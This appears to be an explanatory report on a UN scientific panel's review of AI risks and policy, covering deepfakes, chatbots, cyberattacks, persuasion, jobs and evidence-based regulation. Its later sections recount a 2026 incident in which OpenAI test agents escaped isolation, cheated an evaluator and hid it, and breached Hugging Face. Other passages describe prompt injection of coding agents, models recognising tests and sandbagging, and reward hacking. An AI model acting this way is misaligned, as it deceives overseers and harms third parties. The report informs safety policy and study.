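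Most adult victims are women. The UN panel reports that about 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, and Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. These percentages don't measure how many women were harmed. A closer measure is a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, in which 2.2%, or roughly 350 people, said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent.

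Criminals also use AI-made voices and videos to impersonate people. In one experiment, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fraudsters have used such fakes to trick company executives into transferring millions. Bengio and colleagues found no reliable figures on how often such impersonation happens, partly because victims are too embarrassed to report it.

The deaths that the UN panel links to chatbots are harder to interpret. The panel blames sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Training based on people's preferences can reward sycophancy because people prefer answers that agree with them. In the case that a 14-year-old boy's mother described to Congress, the boy told the chatbot about his severe distress, but it stayed in character. It did not say that it was a machine, suggest professional help or alert an adult.

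The panel also cites lawsuits, psychiatric research on delusions, and studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. This evidence shows that chatbots have given dangerous replies to vulnerable people and that some users died after long exchanges with them, but it cannot show how many of those users would otherwise have lived. According to the panel, at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and in a group that large some people would die by suicide whatever the chatbots wrote. Researchers would need to compare similar people with and without a chatbot to measure the effect. The panel also reports evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term about as well as human company.

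Attackers use AI to break into computers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues add that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled criminals.

It is less clear how many attacks AI has caused. One security firm reported that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, rose by 87% in a year. Bengio and colleagues think AI contributed little to such increases. They are much more confident that it contributed to the growth in phishing, where attackers send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money, because AI is good at writing convincing messages. Better detection can also make attacks appear more common. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote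 that nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish without human help, but the Hugging Face breach in July made that statement out of date.

The UN panel's medical example comes from Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In *Viability of machine translation for healthcare in low-resourced languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2025) found that translation software had turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. It also told a patient who had received intravenous antibiotics that they had received "intravenous insecticides". The UN panel notes that such errors can be life-threatening, but it cites no case of a patient being harmed by one.

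### Effects shown in tests

The UN panel cites a figure on persuasion from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025). In its experiments, 76,977 people talked to AI models about policy issues, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Further training after a model's initial training made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These gains are relative, so a model that had moved opinion by 6 percentage points would move it by about 9 after a 51% gain.

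The UN panel also reports that 15% to 40% of the claims made by models optimised for persuasion were probably misinformation, and that false claims were as persuasive as true ones. In one experiment, a model trained to persuade moved opposition voters by up to 25 points.

AI does not have to be better than people at persuasion to be useful to a propagandist, because it is cheaper. Bengio and colleagues compare several experiments that included human writers:

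| Subject | Participants | Change after AI content | Change after human content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issues | 25,982 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 points | 23 points |
| Answers to trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 points | 9 points |

The human propaganda in the second row came from real covert campaigns, and AI nearly matched it. But outside the laboratory, a propagandist must first get people's attention, which often costs more than writing the text, and compete with opposing views. Bengio and colleagues report that only about 1% of the content social media platforms flag as misleading is AI-generated.

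They are more cautious here than the UN panel. The panel wrote in one chapter that there were documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced" by deepfakes, but acknowledged in a later chapter that experts disagree about such cases. It also cites a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, which doesn't show whether the deepfakes changed any votes. In the panel's most dramatic case, Romania's annulled presidential election, the AI-related dispute was about how often a platform had shown users content supporting one candidate.

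The evidence on software flaws is stronger. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must produce an input that triggers a known flaw in real software. According to the UN panel, the best models of 2026 succeeded in 83.1% of the tasks, compared with 22.6% for the best a year earlier. The flaws were already known, so the score does not measure how well AI discovers new ones.

There is evidence that AI systems can find flaws in software. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, as well as others that they had not. The UN panel describes an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tests had run 5 million times without detecting it.

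Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it began using such models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but by its own figures the increase is at least 1,300%. Mozilla published the Firefox numbers itself, so the evidence does not come only from the company that built the model. In all these cases people used AI to repair software, but an attacker could use the same discoveries to break in.

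AI agents are also vulnerable to attack. Researchers hid instructions in documents and code that popular coding agents would read, and got the agents to run malicious commands. The highest success rate they recorded was 84%.

Models have broken their safety instructions in laboratory experiments, misled the people assessing them, and recognised that they were being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that recognising tests became more common during 2025. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous skill. Passing a safety test is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than it used to be, though failing one is still informative.

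### Risks that are inferred or disputed

The UN panel wrote that "studies show" AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It cited none of these studies at that point.

The best direct test found little benefit from AI for beginners. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). So few succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and people with AI did slightly better on most individual tasks. The models also dated from mid-2025, so later ones might help more. The UN panel's report does not cite the trial, which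 came out more than four months earlier.

Tests of knowledge have produced different results. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Anthropic found that one of its models, without its usual safeguards, substantially helped people with harmless tasks that stand in for steps towards acquiring a biological weapon. Both results are compatible with the trial, because it is easier for a model to give a correct answer than to help a beginner carry out the work. A would-be attacker also needs equipment and restricted materials.

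The UN panel's claim is therefore reasonable for expert advice but doubtful for laboratory skill. Better evidence will be hard to get, since a realistic experiment could break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Several companies added safeguards to their models in 2025 as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices.

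The UN panel cites two studies on jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the coal mine?*, used US payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large language models, small labor market effects*, found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages in Denmark. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors published an update in August 2026 that put the US gap at 19%, though its title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

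The UN panel treats the contrast between the Danish and American results as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Danish institutions may well matter, but this comparison cannot prove it, because the Danish study measured average effects on workers in exposed jobs, while the American one compared how the youngest workers fared with how others did. Both results could be right even if the two labour markets worked in the same way.

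Neither study found mass unemployment, so predictions of it depend on economic models. The UN panel cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.71% in total over ten years. In a scenario at the other extreme, AI can do nearly all work. Once it has taken over about 80% of tasks, output rises roughly tenfold, while wages fall sharply and workers' share of national income drops from around 60% towards zero. The scenario does not show how likely such automation is.

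As a reason for optimism, the panel also says that roughly 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Its executive summary changes this to "over 60%" and 1945, and omits that the figure covers only the United States.

One part of the risk from concentration of power is well measured, and the other is speculative. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of all these models. ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and Nvidia in the United States each control at least 80% of the world market for one step in making advanced AI chips.

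The UN panel infers a danger of "authoritarian capture" from this. To support its statement that concentration creates a risk of authoritarianism, it cites an article on "technofascism" by Mark Coeckelbergh, a member of the panel, and a polemical book by the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis. Both works argue about where concentration could lead, but neither measures what it has done. A study of 37 countries that the panel cites elsewhere is more useful. It found that language models rate countries with tighter control of the media more favourably, which suggests that governments can influence AI through the text it learns from.

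Scientists warn of a catastrophic loss of control because models sometimes disobey instructions in experiments, nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and companies are giving AI agents more freedom to act. The UN panel adds that AI increasingly helps to build AI, which could make later systems harder to control. The panel says developers generate 75% of their new code with AI, a figure from a blog post by Google's chief executive about his own company.

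There is some evidence for each step, but the conclusion that the steps will lead to catastrophe is an inference. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause one. In the United Nations press release, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That statement would be true whether the chance was one in three or one in a million, and the UN panel gives no estimate.

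### How fast deployment makes the risks worse

The UN panel's warning about "rapid, unchecked deployment" names two problems, speed and a lack of checks. Nobody disputes the speed. The UN panel notes that the internet took about 15 years to reach a billion users once the World Wide Web had made it easy to use. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. But several of the risks have causes that a slower release would not remove:

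| Risk | What fast deployment adds | What would remain if deployment slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Tools reach abusers before developers build in safeguards | Models that abusers have already downloaded |
| Harmful chatbot replies | Millions of vulnerable people use chatbots before anyone tests their safety | Training that rewards flattery |
| Cyberattacks | Software makers have less time to repair flaws | Decades of old, insecure code |
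| Medical mistranslation | Clinics may adopt software that nobody has tested in their language | A shortage of text for training in smaller languages |
| Political persuasion | Campaigns can use persuasive models before regulators respond | Developers who train models to persuade |
| Deception in tests | Evaluators have less time to devise better tests | No dependable way to detect deception |
| Biological weapons | Companies may release a model before they know how much it helps novices | Specialised biological tools that are already public |
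| Job loss | Workers and schools have less time to adapt | Employers' wish to cut costs |
| Concentration of power | Countries become dependent before they have alternatives | The high cost of chips and training |
| Loss of control | Companies give agents access to more systems before they can supervise them | Goals that differ from what developers intended |

Concentration of power is the risk least related to speed, because training a leading model is so expensive that few organisations could do it at any pace. Slowing deployment through approval procedures that smaller rivals could not afford might even help the largest companies.

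Cybersecurity shows how much the way a model is released can matter. In April 2026, developers gave their strongest models for finding security flaws to a selected group of organisations and withheld them from the public. This let the chosen defenders start work before attackers had access. But it also delayed access for the organisations left out, which the UN panel sees as a sign of how unevenly AI's capabilities are shared across the world.

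Community health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI assistant that translates to and from Kinyarwanda. A general delay in using AI for medical translation would have kept this helpful tool from them because a different one fails in Tigrinya. The panel recommends testing and adapting systems for each language before using them where mistakes are dangerous, which would slow some uses much more than others.

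### The benefits beside the risks

The UN panel's strongest examples of benefits come from AI built for a single purpose. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved patients' sight because an existing network of clinics could treat those who needed it.

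General-purpose chatbots have a more mixed record. In a 2025 trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores in mathematics practice by 48%, and a version that gave hints instead of answers raised them by 127%. When the students later sat a test without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than classmates who had never had one, despite their higher practice scores. The version with hints largely avoided this harm.

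The UN panel is sometimes less careful with claims about AI's benefits than with claims about its risks. In its executive summary, it credits automated laboratories with speeding up the discovery of materials more than tenfold. In the body of the report, it describes the same result as a tenfold increase in the amount of data the laboratories collect, which need not produce ten times as many discoveries. The panel also reports that an AI medical assistant sorted patients with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for a foreign rival. Its source is a trade magazine article about the assistant, which is a product of Sber, a Russian state-owned bank.

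Benefits and risks often come from the same ability. A model that finds software flaws can help protect a hospital's computers or help someone attack them, and a chatbot that changes minds can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,190 people in which a short conversation with an AI model reduced such beliefs by 16.5 points. An outright government ban on persuasive AI would also prevent uses like this one.

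### Gaps the panel admits

The UN panel ends its report with a list of subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", two of them economic. Studies show that AI can save time on particular tasks, but economists do not know whether those savings will lead to growth across whole economies, or whether new jobs will be good ones. Companies can also make AI's effect on jobs harder to judge by blaming it for redundancies they would have made anyway.

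Most of this research covers rich countries, large firms and people in formal employment. The panel warns that policies based on this research may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. The panel wants national statistics offices to measure AI's effects directly, with data from AI developers.

AI's use of energy, water and minerals is growing, but companies have no standard way to measure or report it. Little is known about the combined effects of AI's supply chain, from mines and chip factories to the workers who label training data.

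The panel has also found little evidence on whether the rules for AI work. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' own codes of ethics, and found that few include measures of their real-world effects. Some include measures only of inputs, such as money spent or staff trained. A government could therefore learn from the panel which rules other countries have adopted, but usually not whether those rules prevented harm.

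Researchers have not followed people for long enough to know what years of using AI will do to them. They have case studies and records of how much time people spend with chatbots, but these don't show how people change over time. The panel believes that AI is weakening people's shared sense of what is true, but it concedes that the way private conversations with chatbots lead to changes across a whole society "remains poorly understood".

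## Can scientific advice keep pace with AI?

Governments want evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but it may arrive too late to act on. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this the evidence dilemma, a term from the International AI Safety Report. A government that acts early may impose a rule that turns out to be useless or harmful, but if it waits, it may learn what it needed to know from damage that has already occurred. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa described the preliminary report as the best evidence available "in a field that changes faster than any of us can write about".

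In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. A new technology is easy to control while nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and control is difficult. Ozone scientists faced this problem too, but they could study CFC-11 from 1974 to 1987 without the molecule changing. By the time AI researchers finish a careful study, companies have often replaced the models in it.

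### How far AI moves between reports

The UN panel's main figure for the speed of AI progress comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives AI agents software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. A model's "time horizon" is the human time required for tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts. The panel wrote that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. A chart in its report gives a doubling time of 6.6 months for the earlier trend and 4.6 months for the period since October 2024.

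If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. Between two annual reports, the length of task would therefore grow by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times, at the slow end of the panel's range, and by 2^(12/4), or 8 times, at the fast end. If the best model could handle one-hour tasks when one report came out, its successor a year later would handle tasks of between 3.3 and 8 hours. The same sum gives the growth during other official processes, on the assumption that the trend continues:

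| Interval | Length | Growth if tasks double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face breach to the panel's brief | 62 days | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| The panel's first meeting to its preliminary report | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| The preliminary report to the Global Dialogue of May 2027 | 10 months | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
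| One annual report to the next | 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| The new mandate for talks on autonomous weapons | 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |

A long delay also makes the outcome harder to predict. The two ends of the range are close together after two months but differ by a factor of six after two years. Diplomats know their procedures are slow. The official who opened a UN session with the panel's co-chairs spoke of "how bureaucratic and slow this place sometimes can be", according to a United Nations transcript.

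The time horizon covers only part of what governments worry about. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success, and a model that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for many jobs. Harms such as sexual deepfakes and errors in medical translation do not follow the time horizon. The measure is most relevant to AI agents, because it indicates how much work they can do before a person needs to step in, but an agent that can work eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

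### Scores that went out of date

The panel's mathematics score quickly became outdated. It came from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides into four tiers. The panel reported that the best score on the three easier tiers had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Its chart ends in the spring, but on 12 June, nearly three weeks before the panel published, Epoch issued a corrected set that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, as it explained in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

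By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score had been about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it was now too easy to show which of two leading models is better. A test that AI models almost entirely failed at the time of one summer's assessment could therefore be of little use by the next.

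One of the panel's charts, which shows METR's time horizons on a scale marked only up to four hours, was already out of date when it was published. In May, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Another chart shows Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines roughly 40 benchmarks, on a scale marked up to 150. By September, more than two months after publication, GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

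The report's other scores had less room to change or were less informative about the future. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best models answered about 95% of questions correctly, up from 36% in 2023. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for AI, had climbed from 8% to 45% in 16 months and could still rise much further.

The panel's conclusion that AI was advancing quickly still held, because each score that changed moved in the direction the panel had described. Readers who relied on the July figures in October would have underestimated what AI could do. A government that had written one of these scores into a rule would have been worse off, because the test itself might no longer have worked.

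The panel suggested ways to keep measurements of AI systems useful for longer. Developers and researchers could test agents in realistic settings that change over time, where a model cannot succeed by memorising published answers. They could also monitor systems after release, when users give them tasks that testers did not anticipate. Realistic tests cost more to build than question-and-answer tests, and the panel found that few organisations had invested enough in them. It still judged the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

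### The cost of waiting: an illustration

An example with invented numbers can show when it makes sense to wait for better evidence. Suppose a harm would cost 100 and has a 10% chance of happening, and a precaution that costs 2 would prevent it completely. A government can pay for the precaution now, or wait until the evidence shows for certain whether the harm is coming and pay only if it is. But if the harm is coming, there is a chance q that it comes before the evidence does.

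Acting now costs 2 in every case. Waiting costs nothing in the nine cases out of ten in which there was no danger. In the tenth, the government suffers the full 100 with probability q and otherwise pays 2 in time. The expected cost of waiting is:

0.1 × (100q + 2(1 − q))

If q is 0.3, waiting costs 0.1 × (30 + 1.4) = 3.14, so the government should act now. If q is 0.1, waiting costs 0.1 × (10 + 1.8) = 1.18, so it should wait. The two choices cost the same when q is about 0.18. Two governments that agree on the size and likelihood of a harm can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to act today if one expects the evidence sooner.

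Faster advice lowers q, the chance that a harm already on its way arrives before the next report. Suppose that this chance is 3% in each month until the harm arrives. Over a 12-month reporting cycle, q is about 0.31, and waiting is a mistake. Over two months, q is about 0.06, and the expected loss from waiting is only 0.78. With these numbers, waiting is justified for a little over six months.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the precaution works perfectly. If it stopped the harm only half the time, acting now would cost 2 + (0.1 × 50) = 7, while waiting with q at 0.3 would cost 6.64. The government should then wait, whereas with a perfect precaution it should act. The answer also depends on the size of the harm. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, and the precaution worked perfectly, the break-even value of q would fall below 0.02. People who fear a catastrophe will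 therefore want to act on evidence that others find too weak.

The illustration also assumes that everyone accepts the 10% estimate, that waiting brings certainty, and that the precaution will be as cheap and effective later as it is now. In practice, evidence seldom brings certainty, and a later precaution may not work at all against a model that people have already downloaded. But a precaution may also become cheaper or better as engineers learn more, which would favour waiting.

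### The argument over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He said regulation should be based on empirical evidence. Around that time, many researchers and companies called for the same thing, which they referred to as evidence-based AI policy.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. The evidence for harms that are hard to measure, or that have never happened before, will always look weak. Companies also hold much of the evidence and can decide what to publish. They compare the demand for more proof with the arguments that tobacco companies used in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s to delay regulation.

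Casper and his co-authors wanted the first AI rules to produce more evidence. They listed 15 goals for such rules, including registers of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would require developers to disclose information but would not forbid them to build anything, so they are easier to justify while the risks are uncertain.

Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues (2025) were more favourable to evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*. Their co-authors included Yejin Choi and Fei-Fei Li, who have both briefed the Security Council. They pointed out that policy fields differ in what they accept as evidence, so governments first have to decide what counts as evidence in AI policy. They recommended incentives for testing models before release, more openness from companies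 about their safety practices, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

The two papers therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. They leave open what a government should do about a severe risk while it is still collecting the evidence, and governments cannot settle that question with an incident register.

Economists have a general argument for waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when the decision cannot be reversed and better information is coming. Regulation can be hard to reverse because companies arrange their business around it, and large ones may defend rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Early rules may also aim at the wrong target, as computing thresholds do when developers learn to get better performance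 from the same amount of computation.

Some early warnings about AI have later looked excessive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far. Companies have also released many models more powerful than GPT-4 since the 2023 open letter asked for a pause, and no catastrophe has followed. The signatories may still have judged the risk correctly, since a danger with a 10% chance fails to appear nine times out of ten. But a pause would certainly have delayed the benefits of those models.

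Arrow and Fisher's argument can also support early action, because some harms are irreversible too. It supports waiting if a rule would be expensive and hard to repeal and people could repair the harm, but acting early if the precaution is cheap and the damage would be permanent. California compromised a year after Newsom's veto, when he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, much as both papers had recommended.

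Governments could also save time by debating and deciding in advance how they will respond to particular evidence. Holden Karnofsky described this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, a government might decide that if tests show a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer must add specified safeguards before release. Leading developers already set thresholds of this kind for themselves, but the UN panel found that no standard evaluation or outside check supports them. For an international version, governments would need to agree on the threshold and on who does the testing.

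### The Hugging Face incident

Ten days after the UN panel published its preliminary report, AI agents in an OpenAI test began attacking Hugging Face. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and notes that OpenAI did not detect it for days. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and deliberately left out some guardrails.

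The attack was part of a longer series of events. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that between May and July the agents got past network restrictions and communicated across test runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No person directed the individual steps. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

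The known damage was small. Scientific American reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and the company found no evidence of changes to its public models. The only customer content affected was five datasets, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. These apparently related to CyberGym, the benchmark the UN panel had quoted in its report, or to ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was using. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents also did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure, so they were still running on computers that OpenAI controlled.

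Some of the activity began in May, when the panel was still writing its preliminary report. The panel described AI systems that broke safety instructions "in laboratory settings" because those were the cases it could read about. Records of a more serious case were already accumulating at OpenAI, though staff there may not have looked at them. The evidence was delayed because the panel could not read those records, so more meetings or faster drafting would not have helped.

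### The brief as a test of faster advice

On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible for the intrusion Hugging Face had reported five days earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The UN panel released its first thematic brief 62 days later, on 21 September. METR published its investigation on 26 August, so it was available to the panel for the last 26 of those days. The brief came out two days before the Security Council met on AI, in time for diplomats to read it.

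The panel was able to publish this quickly partly because it released an unedited version and promised to post updates. It relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's findings and earlier research, and did not investigate the incident itself. The haste shows in its press release, which prints the same long sentence from one member twice in a row.

The incident met each of the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio named when the panel released the brief:

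- A misaligned goal. The agents worked together to cheat on an evaluation, which nobody had asked them to do.
- The capability to pursue it. They got into real systems that belonged to another company.
- An environment that allows it. The barriers around the test did not hold, and OpenAI did not notice in time.

The panel separated its account of what had happened from its discussion of what might happen with more capable agents. It could cite records of past events, but its discussion of future agents relied on reasoning that greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal its actions. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might occur. A government could therefore accept the panel's account of the summer's events and still doubt its concerns about the future.

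The news coverage was less careful. The panel had reviewed practices from other industries as options, without recommending any, but Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* said the panel "wants" layered defences, including kill switches, and the UN's own news service wrote that it had called for stronger safeguards. The panel encouraged such readings by saying in its press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a stronger claim than a single incident can support.

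### Misaligned agents or poor security?

Recorded Future, a security company, sees the incident mainly as a failure of governance and control. It observed that the techniques were largely familiar from attacks by human hackers, which suggests that well-understood defences could have stopped many of them. An expert told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's arrangements. The UN panel accepted much of this. It found that "several layers" of protection had failed at once, including network isolation, monitoring and response, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

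Poor security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face. To explain why they tried, the panel turned to how developers train AI agents. Training rewards a model for a high score, and sometimes the easiest way to get one is to exploit a weakness in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. A student who gets hold of the marking scheme is doing something similar. In reward tampering, the model interferes with the process that produces the score, like a student who changes the marks.

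The panel also distinguished misalignment from ordinary error. Making a system more competent usually reduces errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but it can make misalignment worse, because a system pursuing the wrong goal gets better at reaching it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a widely read blog post, similarly called the breach a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend.

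METR's evidence mostly supports this reading. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), it concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. That fits a system rewarded for scores in training, and doesn't suggest any wish to harm Hugging Face. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined in, so a fault in a single run cannot explain the attack. The other 500 may have behaved differently or may never have had the opportunity to join.

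METR's investigation has limits. OpenAI brought in METR, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that the work was planned as a short review of specific questions. METR said it was not investigating the root cause. Its findings are therefore more informative about the agents than about the decisions at OpenAI that allowed them to get out. Conclusions about the agents' motives also depend partly on the reasoning they wrote down, and the UN panel had warned in July that such text is useful only if it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

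Describing the agents in human terms can make the misalignment interpretation seem stranger than it is. Global Issues reported that some agents had chosen to "sacrifice" themselves for the group, and a popular podcaster spoke of successive "AI civilisations". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), criticised this framing, as Delangue did at the Security Council. But the argument about training requires only that training rewarded high scores and that the resulting agents took actions likely to raise them.

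The two readings are compatible, because misalignment is the first of the panel's conditions and weak security is the third. If either had been absent, the agents would probably not have broken into Hugging Face. Better isolation is the more urgent remedy, since engineers already know how to provide much of it and it helps under either reading. Isolation may become less reliable as agents get better at finding gaps, and then how developers train them will matter more. The incident is not evidence of how often agents would behave like this in ordinary products, because OpenAI was testing their ability to attack and had relaxed some of the usual restrictions.

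### What aviation and medicine offer

Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel who studies AI safety, said that people in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. The panel, which also looked at nuclear power, noted that AI failures can cross national borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

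Aviation has a procedure for giving advice before the evidence is complete. Under international rules, the country investigating a serious air accident should circulate a preliminary report within 30 days and try to publish the final one within a year. The preliminary report covers the basic facts, so airlines and manufacturers can respond while investigators work out the cause. Investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and the flight recorders. The UN panel had no right to any evidence and took about twice as long as 30 days, so it could not have promised to meet that deadline.

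Pilots also report mistakes that did not end in an accident. NASA has run a confidential system for such reports in the United States since 1976, and pilots who use it can get some protection from penalties. With a similar system for AI, other developers could have learned before July about the behaviour at OpenAI, if someone there had noticed it and chosen to report it.

Companies must usually test a drug in trials before they sell it, and regulators collect reports of side effects afterwards. Britain set up its reporting scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors had prescribed it for years before anyone established the link. AI developers release products much faster than drug companies do, and often change them after release, so reports of problems after release may matter even more for AI than for drugs.

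Lu warned that these practices may not be enough for agents that are increasingly capable and hard to monitor. Some AI models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so testing them can be less reliable than inspecting an aircraft wing for cracks. Reporting systems also depend on someone noticing a problem, and OpenAI took days to notice an attack that came from its own test.

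## What happens when the experts disagree?

The people who gave the two readings of the Hugging Face breach largely accepted the same facts. Many disputes about AI are like this, so a government can collect more facts and still get conflicting advice. The widest disputes are about whether people could permanently lose control of AI, how fast it will change economies, and whether focusing on future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI already harms.

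### Could a loss of control be catastrophic, and how soon?

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, but the three disagree about the dangers of the technology they helped create. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He is concerned mainly because people have never before made anything that might soon be smarter than they are. Such a system could talk people into causing chaos, design viruses or launch devastating cyberattacks. In December 2024 he had put the risk at 10% to 20% over thirty years, so he now thinks a similar danger could arrive much sooner.

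Bengio worries most about AI that acts rather than only answering questions. He told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Paul Christiano, an American researcher who works on aligning AI systems with human intentions, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

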